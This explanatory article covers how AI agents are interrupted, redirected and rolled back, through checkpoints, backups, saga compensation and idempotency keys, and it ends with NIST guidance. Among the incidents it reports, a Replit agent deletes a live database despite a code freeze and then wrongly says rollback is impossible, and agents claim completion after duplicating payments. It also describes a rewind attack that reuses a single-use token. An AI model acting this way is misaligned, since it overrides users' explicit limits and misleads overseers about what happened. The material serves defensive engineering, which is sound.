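An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. Whether it has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated value of taking action a in state s. After each action, the agent receives a reward r, reaches a new state s′, and moves its estimate toward a target. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Two common methods use different targets:

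- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

When someone forces the robot back inside, Sarsa's estimate of the value of going outside includes the forced move. Q-learning uses the best action the robot could have taken, so the interruption doesn't lower its estimate. In the example, with γ = 1, Sarsa's estimate is 0.5 and Q-learning's is 1. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent still gets enough chances to explore, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

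The theory doesn't cover an agent that works out in advance that it can't finish a task if someone stops it. It also applies only indirectly to most of today's agents, because a language model doesn't normally change its weights during a run. The problem could arise if developers later trained a model on recorded sessions and scored every interrupted task as a failure.

### Changing the request midway

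Redirecting an agent preserves more of its work than ending the run, but the agent may keep following its old instructions for a while. Joshi describes some harnesses that hold a new message until the current turn ends and others that add it at the next step. Neither method affects a command that is already running.

The computer that runs the model can also keep working on the old request. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) canceled requests on vLLM, widely used software for running models. Over 18 trials, 170 tokens (words or parts of words) of outdated output still arrived after cancellation. Their system, RETIRE, numbers each version of a task. When a new version replaces an old one, RETIRE first blocks the old version's output and then reuses whatever earlier computation still applies. This reduced the wait for the new version's first output by a median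 of 17.1%. A harness could follow the same order by rejecting tool calls based on the old request before it starts on the new one.

The agent then has to use the new information. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks, sending an essential addition to the request partway through. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 tasks with the addition and 22 without it, while Mistral Large 3 completed 36 and 14. The models used the new information, but even the best one failed almost half the tasks. The test doesn't show how many of these failures were due to the interruption, because the comparison runs never received the full request. The additions also didn't invalidate any earlier work, which makes them an easy kind of change to handle.

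Zhai and colleagues deal with the harder kind in *Revisable by Design*. They separate what an agent believes from what it has changed in the world. Its beliefs are in its context, so a harness can always remove them by deleting text. Changes to the world may be hard or impossible to undo, and they limit how much of a task the agent can still revise.

Suppose an agent planning a company dinner has read the guests' calendars, saved a guest list, reserved an indoor restaurant and hired a photographer, in that order. The user now wants an outdoor barbecue. Zhai and colleagues' method looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and can't be exactly reversed, which is the restaurant reservation. It keeps the calendar search and guest list, but removes the reservation and everything after it from the agent's context, undoes or compensates for those actions, and has the agent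 make a new plan.

Zhai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no other rollback point requires less compensation and discarded work in total. But the proof covers only plans that go back to a single point and undo everything after it. In this example, the method would also cancel the photographer, who could have worked at the barbecue. Canceling only the restaurant would require less compensation and discard less work.

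They tested the method with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks, and another model scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Response to the changed request | Quality | Earlier actions discarded per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had the full request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Add the new instruction and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
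| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict did about as well as starting again and discarded far less work, but the agent processed about 17% more text. When the user narrowed the request, going back scored 2.72, compared with 1.92 for carrying on. When the user only added a requirement, the two scores were almost the same (3.60 and 3.63). Rollback seems worthwhile mainly when the new request rules out something the agent has already done. These tests ran the undo steps on simulated tools, whereas a real restaurant might refuse to cancel.

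## Restoring earlier state

If nobody stops a harmful action in time, the next option is rollback. Five ways of saving the earlier state are common. The restore times below are rough because they depend mostly on the amount of data.

| Method | What it saves | When | Who or what saves it | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File checkpoint | Files in the agent's working folder | Before an edit or at each new request | The harness | About a second |
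| Version control, such as Git | Files that someone has added to the project's history | At each commit | The person or agent making the commit | Seconds |
| Snapshot | A whole disk or virtual machine at one moment | On a schedule or before a risky step | The operator or cloud provider | Seconds to minutes |
| Database log | Every change to the data, in order | As each change takes effect | The database software | Minutes to hours |
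| Backup | A full copy of the data | On a schedule, often nightly | The operator or hosting company | Minutes to days |

Git can't restore uncommitted work or files that a project excludes from it, which usually include password files and large data files. The project's folder also holds the only copy of the history unless someone uploads it elsewhere. The agent that deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds destroyed Git's stored contents along with them.

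An administrator can use a database log to recover changes made since the last backup. Suppose a company copies its database at 2:00 a.m. and an agent deletes the customer table at 2:31 p.m. Restoring only the backup would lose more than 12 hours of orders. With the log, the administrator can load the 2:00 a.m. copy and have the database software repeat every later change made before the deletion.

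If the copy is 500 gigabytes and loads at 200 megabytes a second (invented figures), loading takes about 42 minutes. If the software then repeats the changes ten times as fast as they originally happened, that takes another 75 minutes. The company is running again in about two hours, but it still has to separately recover any orders that came in after 2:31 p.m., because the software repeats changes only up to that time.

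### What a checkpoint leaves out

Some harnesses copy a file only when their own editing tool is about to change it, so if the agent deletes the file with a shell command, there is no copy to restore. Copying the whole folder before each command preserves the file, but it doesn't cover commands that change other folders or a remote service.

Products differ in what a rollback covers. Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent, has one of the broader rollbacks. According to its documentation, which The Stack quoted in 2025, a rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent. A broader rollback undoes more damage but also discards more work worth keeping.

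Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind a session, but Google warns developers that this doesn't undo effects on outside systems. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites this warning in a survey of 12 agent frameworks and coding assistants. It also lists a complaint from Cursor users, who found that undoing one agent's work reverted the work of unrelated agents.

Users need to know these boundaries before something goes wrong, and the agent is a poor source of information about them. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to live systems. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin said he had told the agent 11 times, in capital letters, not to make changes.

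The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. According to Lemkin's post, it said it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback did work, and Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback restored. Some coverage repeated the agent's mistake. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that the changes couldn't be rolled back, although it also quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the company had backups.

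A model can produce a confident answer about backups without having looked for any. A user wrongly told that no backup exists may stop looking for one, or start rebuilding and overwrite recoverable data. A harness could avoid this by getting the list of saved copies, with their dates, directly from the storage system. Replit also tried to make recovery necessary less often. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Masad said the company had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

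In *Remediation*, Vanlightly uses this case and another to argue that agents are bad at repairing their own damage as well as at avoiding it. In the other case, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded, ran the move commands, and lost the files. An agent that is wrong about the current state will plan its repair from the same mistaken belief. We can't tell from two cases how common this is, but they are a good reason to let ordinary software do the restoring.

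### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud services by dividing the job among four agents. Two detect and diagnose the fault but can't change anything. A third attempts a repair, and the fourth, the undo agent, reverses the repair if the repair made things worse. Although it is called an agent, the undo agent makes no decisions of its own and works mechanically through a list.

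STRATUS measures how bad the state of the service is with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The operator chooses the positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. For example, if the weights are 1, 2 and 3, a service with five alerts, two broken guarantees and two unhealthy machines scores 5 + 4 + 6 = 15.

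A repair can contain up to 20 commands. STRATUS keeps it only if the service hasn't crashed and the severity is no higher than before the repair. The severity may rise during the repair, since many repairs involve switching something off first. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade takes the severity from 15 to 22 and then down to 11, so STRATUS keeps it. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of the software, the severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

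STRATUS saves the earlier state of whatever each command changes and adds it to the top of a stack. The undo agent restores these states from the top down. Suppose the repair agent deletes one running copy of a program and then changes the program's settings twice. The undo agent first restores the settings from before the second change, then those from before the first, and finally the deleted copy. If it restored the settings in the opposite order, it would end with the result of the first change instead of the original settings. In the paper's example stack, the last undo step comes 20 seconds after the first.

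STRATUS refuses any command it cannot undo. It can also replace a command with a safer one, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues prove that the severity, measured between repairs, never rises above its starting value, because every repair either passes the check or is undone. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they concede is hard in practice when a repair affects an application's own data or outside systems. It also assumes that no other agent makes changes at the same time.

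The guarantee also doesn't cover all the harm a repair can do. Customers get worse service while the severity is at 30, and undoing the repair doesn't reverse that. A repair that deleted customer records without triggering an alert could leave the score unchanged, and STRATUS would then keep it.

The tests give unusually direct evidence that undoing helps. Using GPT-4o on the 13 repair problems in a benchmark called AIOpsLab, Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the system:

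| Version | Problems solved | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts, each starting where the last one ended | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts, with undo between them | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying barely helped unless the agent first undid the effects of the failed attempt. The best rival system solved six of the 13 problems. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems (50%), while the rival's success rate was 9.2%.

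The ITBench result is weaker than it looks, partly because the artificial fault in eight of those problems disappeared when the agent restarted the affected program. A real fault, such as a wrong setting, would often survive a restart. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might need undo less because it would get more repairs right the first time. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, finds that the evidence for practices like this rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test environments rather than live services.

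### Restoring the agent but not the world

A rollback can cause harm if it restores the agent's memory but not the outside world. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay Bob $500. The agent generates a unique reference number and the bank transfers the money. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent's context no longer shows that Bob was paid, so the agent pays him again.

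Banks and payment companies guard against repeated requests by processing only the first request with a given reference number. This works for ordinary programs, which can save the number and send it again. But the restored agent makes up a new number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank, running the open model Qwen3-32B in the Claude Code harness. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The fault is therefore easy to trigger in this setup, but the test did not measure how often it happens to real users. None of the 12 frameworks and assistants in the survey guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once. Reported problems included duplicate emails and repeated charges.

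*Safe to Resume?* (2026) demonstrates a similar double payment in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The checkpoint recorded that the user had approved an invoice but not that the agent had paid it, so after recovery the workflow paid the invoice again under the same approval. The repeated request had no stable reference number. A harness could fix much of this by creating the number when the user approves the payment and storing it with the approval, so that the bank would recognize the second request as a repeat. This works only for services that check such numbers, which email generally doesn't.

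Restoring an agent can also bring back permissions it has already used. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use token to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to when it received the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the attack worked both times when the service checked only that the token was genuine. It failed when the service kept its own list of used tokens, which the employee couldn't rewind.

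ACRFence is their proposed defense. It sits between the agent and its tools and keeps a log of irreversible calls outside anything that a rollback restores. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers that change from one attempt to the next. There are three possible results:

- **The call has the same purpose as a logged one.** ACRFence returns the saved response without running the call again. The agent receives the bank's original confirmation and carries on.
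- **The call has a different purpose, such as paying Carol instead of Bob.** ACRFence blocks it and shows what has already happened. The call can go ahead only if someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
- **The call would reuse a spent credential.** ACRFence informs the agent before it tries.

Zheng and colleagues hadn't built ACRFence when they published the design, so its error rate is unknown. They acknowledge that the model that compares calls could misjudge one or be misled by an attacker. If Bob is owed $500 on each of two invoices, ACRFence might mistake the second payment for a repeat of the first, return the old confirmation and leave the second invoice unpaid. Comparing invoice numbers would prevent this if the call includes them.

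Existing software can at least partly restore an agent's earlier state. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which tests how five agent frameworks resume interrupted work, describes Crab, a system that restores an agent's sandbox and supplies saved responses so that the agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

### Keeping the lesson from a failed attempt

If a rollback also erases the agent's memory of why its last attempt failed, the agent may make the same mistake again. Replit's rollback, as its documentation described it in 2025, had this drawback because it also removed the conversation. But if the whole conversation is kept, it describes files and settings that no longer exist after the rollback.

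*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RIR that restores the environment and the conversation but keeps a separate memory. The memory holds the goal, general facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. It deliberately leaves out the agent's current situation.

An agent might upgrade a software library, edit ten files to match, and then discover that the payment module runs only on the old version. RIR would restore the files and remove those steps from the conversation. The memory would keep "the payment module needs the old version" but drop "the new version is installed", which is no longer true.

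RIR saves a checkpoint before every action. The agent can request a review when it gets stuck, and the harness also schedules one every four to eight steps, sooner if the last review found signs of trouble. A language model then decides whether to continue or roll back. If it chooses rollback, RIR looks for the latest checkpoint from before the obstacle arose, to keep as much good work as possible. In the library example, that would be the checkpoint just before the upgrade.

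Yu and colleagues tested RIR on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require web searches and other tools. Averaged over the three benchmarks, it completed between 3.0 and 6.6 percentage points more tasks than the best rival method, depending on the model. Tests on the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3 show how much each part contributed:

| Method | Tasks completed |
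|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with no recovery method | 67.89% |
| Rollback without the memory | 69.37% |
| Memory without rollback | 70.48% |
| Both (RIR) | 76.75% |

Each part alone helped only slightly, and most of the gain came from combining them. Rolling back more often didn't improve results. GA-Rollback, an older method, rolled back about three times per science task, compared with about once for RIR. With two of the three models, GA-Rollback scored lower on average than an agent with no recovery method.

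These results measure how many tasks agents finished, not how much harm they repaired. The simulations can return to an earlier state exactly, which a company's systems often can't. On the question-answering tasks, RIR restored only the files in the agent's workspace. RIR's memory treats achievements from an abandoned attempt as history that may no longer hold. But a payment to Bob is still in effect after a rollback, and the agent has to know about it. For an agent that also makes payments, the memory would therefore need another kind of entry for actions that a rollback doesn't undo.

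Research on rollback for agents is scarce. The survey *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined (about 6%), while 269 covered retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The survey describes its counts as rough estimates. Its sample includes benchmarks and background papers that wouldn't be expected to contain a rollback mechanism, which lowers the share. But several rounds of the search specifically targeted rollback and related topics, so the true share may be even lower.

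### What makes a backup dependable

In October 2026, about five weeks before the planned premiere on 22 November, the finished edit of a season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* was lost. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that the cause was human error and that no AI was involved. The newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that the production company, Mastiff, gave an AI agent access to its servers and that the agent deleted the season, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026).

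Aftonbladet relied on unnamed sources and TV4 was investigating a problem with its own show, so neither account is conclusive, and the case is poor evidence about agents. It is still good evidence about backups, because the backup failed regardless of who or what deleted the edit. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that the raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again. TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. Keeping the original material limits the loss when the finished version is gone, but people still have to redo the work.

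A dependable backup needs its own credentials. If the agent's token can delete the live data and the copies, one wrong command can destroy everything, however many copies there are. The agent should be able to request a new backup but not change or delete old ones. After the PocketOS deletion, IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) advised companies to isolate their backups and to treat agents as privileged identities, which means guarding their accounts as closely as those of human administrators.

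The backup must also be stored separately, since PocketOS's ordinary backups were lost along with the volume that held them. Suppose each of two copies has a 5% chance of being unusable. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. But if both copies are on the same disk or in the same account, a single failure can destroy both, so the second copy adds little protection.

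Restoring an earlier state also depends on how long the backups are kept. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and an agent's mistake goes unnoticed for 40 days, every remaining copy contains the mistake.

Finally, someone has to test the backup by restoring it. A message that last night's backup succeeded may mean only that a program finished without an error. A proper test loads the copy onto a separate machine, checks that recent records are there, and opens the application that uses them. A company that runs this test weekly will discover within a week that its backups have stopped working, when it might otherwise find out only when it needs the data. The test also shows how long a restore takes and who has permission to start it, which Crane had to find out during the outage.

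## Compensating for what cannot be restored

A backup can restore a company's own data, but it can't undo a hotel booking or a payment, because another company controls those records. The company has to compensate for them with a new action, such as a cancellation or a refund.

Database researchers developed a method for this in the 1980s. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addressed transactions that ran so long that they delayed shorter ones. It proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other work could run in between. The database would guarantee that either every step finished or compensating transactions ran to make up for a partly finished sequence.

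Each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ back to C₁.

### A trip that falls through

Suppose a travel agency's agent books a trip with the agency's money and then charges the customer (all figures are invented):

| Step | Action | Compensation | Fee for compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a flight for $600 | Cancel the flight | $75 |
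| 2 | Book a hotel for $400 | Cancel the hotel | $40 |
| 3 | Charge the customer's card $1,050 | Refund the charge | None |

The card company declines the charge. Step 3 had no effect, so there is nothing to refund. The software cancels the hotel and gets back $360, then cancels the flight and gets back $525. The agency paid out $1,000 and recovered $885, so it has lost $115.

The order of compensating actions matters, as it does for the undo stack in STRATUS. If the hotel gave a discount to passengers on that flight, canceling the flight first might void the discount while the agency still had the room booked.

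The agent would have avoided the loss by first asking the card company to reserve $1,050, because the company would have refused before the agent booked anything. It generally makes sense to start with steps that are likely to fail and easy to offset, and to leave those that are hard to offset until the end.

Letting other work run between the steps also has a drawback. While the agent held the room, the hotel may have turned away another guest. Canceling the booking frees the room but doesn't help that guest.

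### When the model chooses the steps

In an ordinary saga, a programmer knows the steps in advance and writes a compensation for each. To do the same for an agent, the programmer would have to anticipate every path it might take, such as finding a flight full, booking a train instead and then changing the hotel dates. The software can avoid this by making the agent commit to a plan before it acts, or by working out afterwards what the agent did.

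*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) plans before acting. In its travel example, a model proposes itineraries and the user picks one. The system then turns that itinerary into a saga, with a compensating action and a validity check for each booking. As the saga runs, the system saves confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and a graph of which bookings depend on which. If a booking fails, the system cancels the bookings that depend on it and replans only that part of the trip.

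The travel example only illustrates the design; the tests used four scheduling problems, and the paper presents sample schedules without success rates. In one problem, friends have to reach a wedding in time for photographs, and at 1:00 p.m. an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1, working without SagaLLM, sent a driver to the airport after 1:00, although its own earlier schedule had him arriving there at 12:40. Like the Gemini CLI case, this supports keeping an outside record, but it doesn't show how often SagaLLM's compensations work.

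Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, let the agent choose its steps as it goes. Software between the agent and its tools logs every call with its arguments and result. When a call fails, RAC follows a fixed procedure:

1. If the error looks temporary, it waits and tries the call again.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for an alternative call and tries that.
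3. If that fails too, it reconstructs from the log what the agent did and compensates for all of it, starting with the actions that depended on others.
4. It adds a summary to the agent's context, and the agent decides what to do next.

The agent's model therefore doesn't have to work out how to recover from the failure. A developer can specify that `cancel_flight` compensates for `book_flight`, or the tool's builder can put this in its MCP description. If neither does, RAC still relies on a language model to find the match, as it did in most of the tests.

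If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That is fine for a command that prints a line of text, but RAC would also skip a sent email, because an email tool has no "unsend". Perera and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that raising an error every time a compensation is missing would interrupt ordinary work. RAC could avoid both problems by continuing but listing the email as uncompensated in its summary.

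### How the two systems compared

Perera and colleagues tested RAC against SagaLLM, an ordinary agent, and the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt. They ran each problem three times, using Gemini 2.5 Flash unless stated otherwise.

In simulated customer service, SagaLLM and RAC both succeeded in at least 97% of runs, counting runs where the agent handed the customer to a person and left no side effects. On the telecom tasks, SagaLLM succeeded in every run but completed the task in only 2% of them. RAC completed the task in 99% of runs, using about 1.8 times as much text as SagaLLM.

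RAC was much faster on five planning problems, averaging 14 to 32 seconds, compared with 106 to 646 for SagaLLM. But the ordinary agent also solved all five in every run, about as quickly as RAC, so these problems provide little evidence about compensation.

Three added problems are more informative, because the prompt didn't warn the agent about the failures. These are the successes out of three runs:

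| Problem | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only the flight problem was designed to require undoing several completed actions. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four systems failed all three runs. They suspect hallucination was the cause but say they need more results to draw firm conclusions.

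SagaLLM struggled because an unexpected failure sent it back to planning. In an extra run of the permanent breakdown problem, with the usual limits removed, it went through ten rounds of planning, processed 5 million tokens and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. These compensations are only wasteful in a simulation, but a real airline might charge a fee for each cancellation.

The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM because its published code failed to run, and Perera and colleagues repaired it themselves after getting no reply from its designers. They also report conflicting results for RAC on a Thanksgiving dinner problem, with three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another. RAC's approach looks better suited to surprises, but these tests are too small to show how reliable it is.

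### When the compensation goes wrong

A compensating action is another call to an outside service, and it can fail like any other. Suppose an agent has to cancel ten bookings, and each cancellation independently succeeds 98% of the time (an invented figure). The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In RAC's published pseudocode, a failed compensation ends the rollback and reports an error to the user, so any bookings not yet cancelled stay in place. It would be safer to continue with any cancellations that don't depend on the failed one.

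Researchers have barely tested faults that occur during compensation. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) lists them as one of five kinds of fault that a recovery test should cover, but its experiments cover only three of the other four.

Some compensations also have to happen in a particular order. Revoco, a small open-source project for undoing agents' actions, gives the example of a settled payment in SAP's accounting software. Someone has to void the payment, reopen the items it settled and then post a reversal, which can't itself be reversed. The project's developer wrote these procedures from documentation and hasn't run them on a live system.

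The agent may also lack permission to compensate, especially when it works for another organization. Suppose a company's agent asks a travel firm's agent to book a flight and a hotel, and authorizes only those bookings. If the hotel booking fails after the flight is booked, the travel firm's agent isn't authorized to cancel the flight. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes that the token authorizing the booking also authorize the compensating action, and calls its own proposal "highly contestable". The token should allow the agent to cancel only the booking it made, since a general power to cancel flights would create a new way to do damage.

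A compensation may also need a value that no longer exists. For example, an audit log won't always contain a supplier's old bank account number. Revoco warns that SAP's change log may hide the old number when a company has marked bank details as sensitive.

Compensation can also come after someone has relied on the original action. If an agent creates a customer account by mistake and a colleague then places an order through it, deleting the account could leave an order with no customer. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system that does not undo a step while another effect depends on it or might still arrive. In this example, someone would have to deal with the order before the system deleted the account.

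Undoing an action is sometimes more dangerous than the action itself. If an administrator's agent deletes an account because an attacker has taken it over, an automatic rollback could give the attacker access again. Revoco therefore requires a person to confirm before it restores any account.

### Preventing a second refund

Suppose an agent has charged a customer $80 by mistake and asks the payment company for a refund, but the request times out. The refund may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply got lost. If the agent gives up, the customer may never get the money back, and if it tries again, the customer may get $160.

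Checking first seems like the obvious solution, but it can fail:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent requests the refund |
| 10:00:30 | The request times out |
| 10:00:35 | The agent checks the account and finds no refund |
| 10:00:40 | The agent requests the refund again, and it goes through |
| 10:01:30 | The payment company finishes processing the original request |

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking can prevent duplicate requests without a known limit on how long a request may take. If an agent always completes the task after its original request fails, it must eventually send another. A slow enough request looks the same to the agent as a failed one, so it sends another in that case too.

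A unique request identifier, or idempotency key, prevents duplicate refunds in the same way that reference numbers prevent duplicate bank transfers. If the original request and every retry carry the key `refund-7781`, the payment company pays only once, for whichever request arrives first, and returns the saved result for the others.

Li tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The six strongest models available were told to do everything exactly once. When an action had worked but the reply got lost, they repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still being processed, they repeated it in 56% of runs. In a comparison of four models, offering identifiers for every action that wasn't already safe to repeat reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The models attached the identifiers in 98% of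 runs with a fault.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that hadn't attached an identifier to the original request or had changed it for the retry, such as by adding `-retry1`. As with restored agents, the harness can prevent this by creating and saving the identifier itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. A retry has to reuse the saved value, because recalculating it after the interval ends would produce a new one. But two intentional, identical refunds within one interval would get the same identifier, so the customer would receive only one.

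Sah and colleagues tested two small models in trials where replies were lost. Retrying without identifiers caused duplicates in 53.33% of trials. Adding identifiers reduced this only to 45.42%, because just three of the 12 tasks used services that recognized them. Those three tasks had no duplicates. Services may also stop recognizing identifiers after a while, so they may treat a retry a week later as a new request.

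If a service doesn't support identifiers, the agent must choose whether to check again, wait, compensate or ask a person. Zhu and colleagues built a planner that considers every outcome consistent with the evidence and recommends what to do next. With its advice, two models verifiably completed 30 of 58 tasks, compared with nine with the evidence alone. But the planner received a list of every possible outcome in advance, which few real services could supply. In a separate test without language models, three simpler methods did as well as the planner.

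A duplicate needs its own compensation, but someone has to notice it first. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer went without the money for a time.

### When nobody can take it back

Some effects, such as the wrong person reading an email, have no compensating call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls for explicit authorization before actions that cause them, as do Waghmare and Sufi. If such an action goes ahead anyway, people can only limit the consequences.

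A leaked password or access key is the easiest case, because its owner can make it worthless. If an agent posts a key in a public channel, deleting the post limits how many people see it, but the company should assume someone has copied the key. It can create a new key, switch its software over and then cancel the old one. If an intruder is already using the old key, the company should cancel it immediately, even if that interrupts service. Either way, the company has to check what the key was used for before it was cancelled, including whether an intruder created other keys with it. Replacing a key doesn't recover data that someone has already downloaded.

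Nobody can replace a leaked salary figure or medical diagnosis in this way. The company can ask the recipient to delete the file, but usually can't verify that they did. It can also tell the people affected what got out, when and to whom, so that they can protect themselves. For example, someone whose passport number has leaked can apply for a new passport, but only after learning about the leak.

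If a message was wrong rather than secret, the sender can correct it. The correction should go to everyone who received the original and say which part was wrong. One wrong record may have led to many messages, so *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If an agent has been quoting from an outdated price list, the company can use these links to find every customer who received a wrong price.

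A correction cannot be unsent either, and a mistake in it can make things worse. If a notice about leaked salaries goes to the wrong mailing list with the figures attached, it leaks them again. So a person should check the text and recipients of a correction before it goes out, even if an agent drafts it.

Some people will have acted on the mistake before the correction arrives. Suppose an agent gives 400 customers the wrong delivery date, and 12 of them take an unpaid day off work to wait for a parcel that doesn't come. A quick correction may spare the other 388 the same trouble. The company can pay the 12 for their lost wages if it asks customers who was affected or gives them an easy way to claim.

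## Standards and laws on logging, oversight and rollback

Most of the controls described so far exist only because a company chose to build them. Railway, for instance, voluntarily extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. Governments have begun to ask for records, human oversight and ways to stop an agent, but mostly in non-binding documents. The EU has a binding law, but its requirements on these points don't apply yet.

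### What NIST asked, and what it heard

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) contains 24 questions for companies and researchers. One is about how far people already use "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for an agent's unwanted actions. Others cover monitoring and human approval of consequential actions. NIST listed nine questions to answer first if time was short, and these included all three topics. The request was meant to gather material for later guidance and imposed no duties.

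Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) wrote NIST's official summary of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5). They report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Commenters also agreed that basic cybersecurity practice still applies but needs adapting. They suggested roles for government that included offering implementation guidance and promoting standards.

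Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest from the think tank Technology Policy Institute, list the specific requests that came up most often among more than 80 substantive comments:

- **Rollback:** Respondents wanted monitoring of running agents combined with the ability to roll back. Elastic, a software company, proposed an operations center that learns how agents normally behave, isolates suspicious ones and rolls back before the damage spreads.
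- **Monitoring:** Several respondents, including the software company Splunk, said that standards for logging were underdeveloped.
- **Approval:** Respondents wanted human oversight to increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, described a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint.

These requests show that companies want rollback, but NIST had asked how much anyone uses it. Some respondents skipped that question, which NIST allowed. Anthropic, for example, answered questions 4(a) and 4(c) but not 4(b), which covered rollback. Elsewhere in its filing, Anthropic says that agents should flag actions that are hard to undo, such as dropping a live database or writing to a large mailing list.

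### Guidance issued since

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents involving agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The guidance followed a summer in which several companies' models broke into real organizations during tests. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also suit those that deploy them.

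The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody directed it to take and that break explicit or implicit limits set by its operator. Incidents caused by prompt injection don't count, because the attacker directed the action. The definition partly fills a gap that Anthropic pointed out in March, when it argued that the usual definition of an incident leaves out harm without an attacker.

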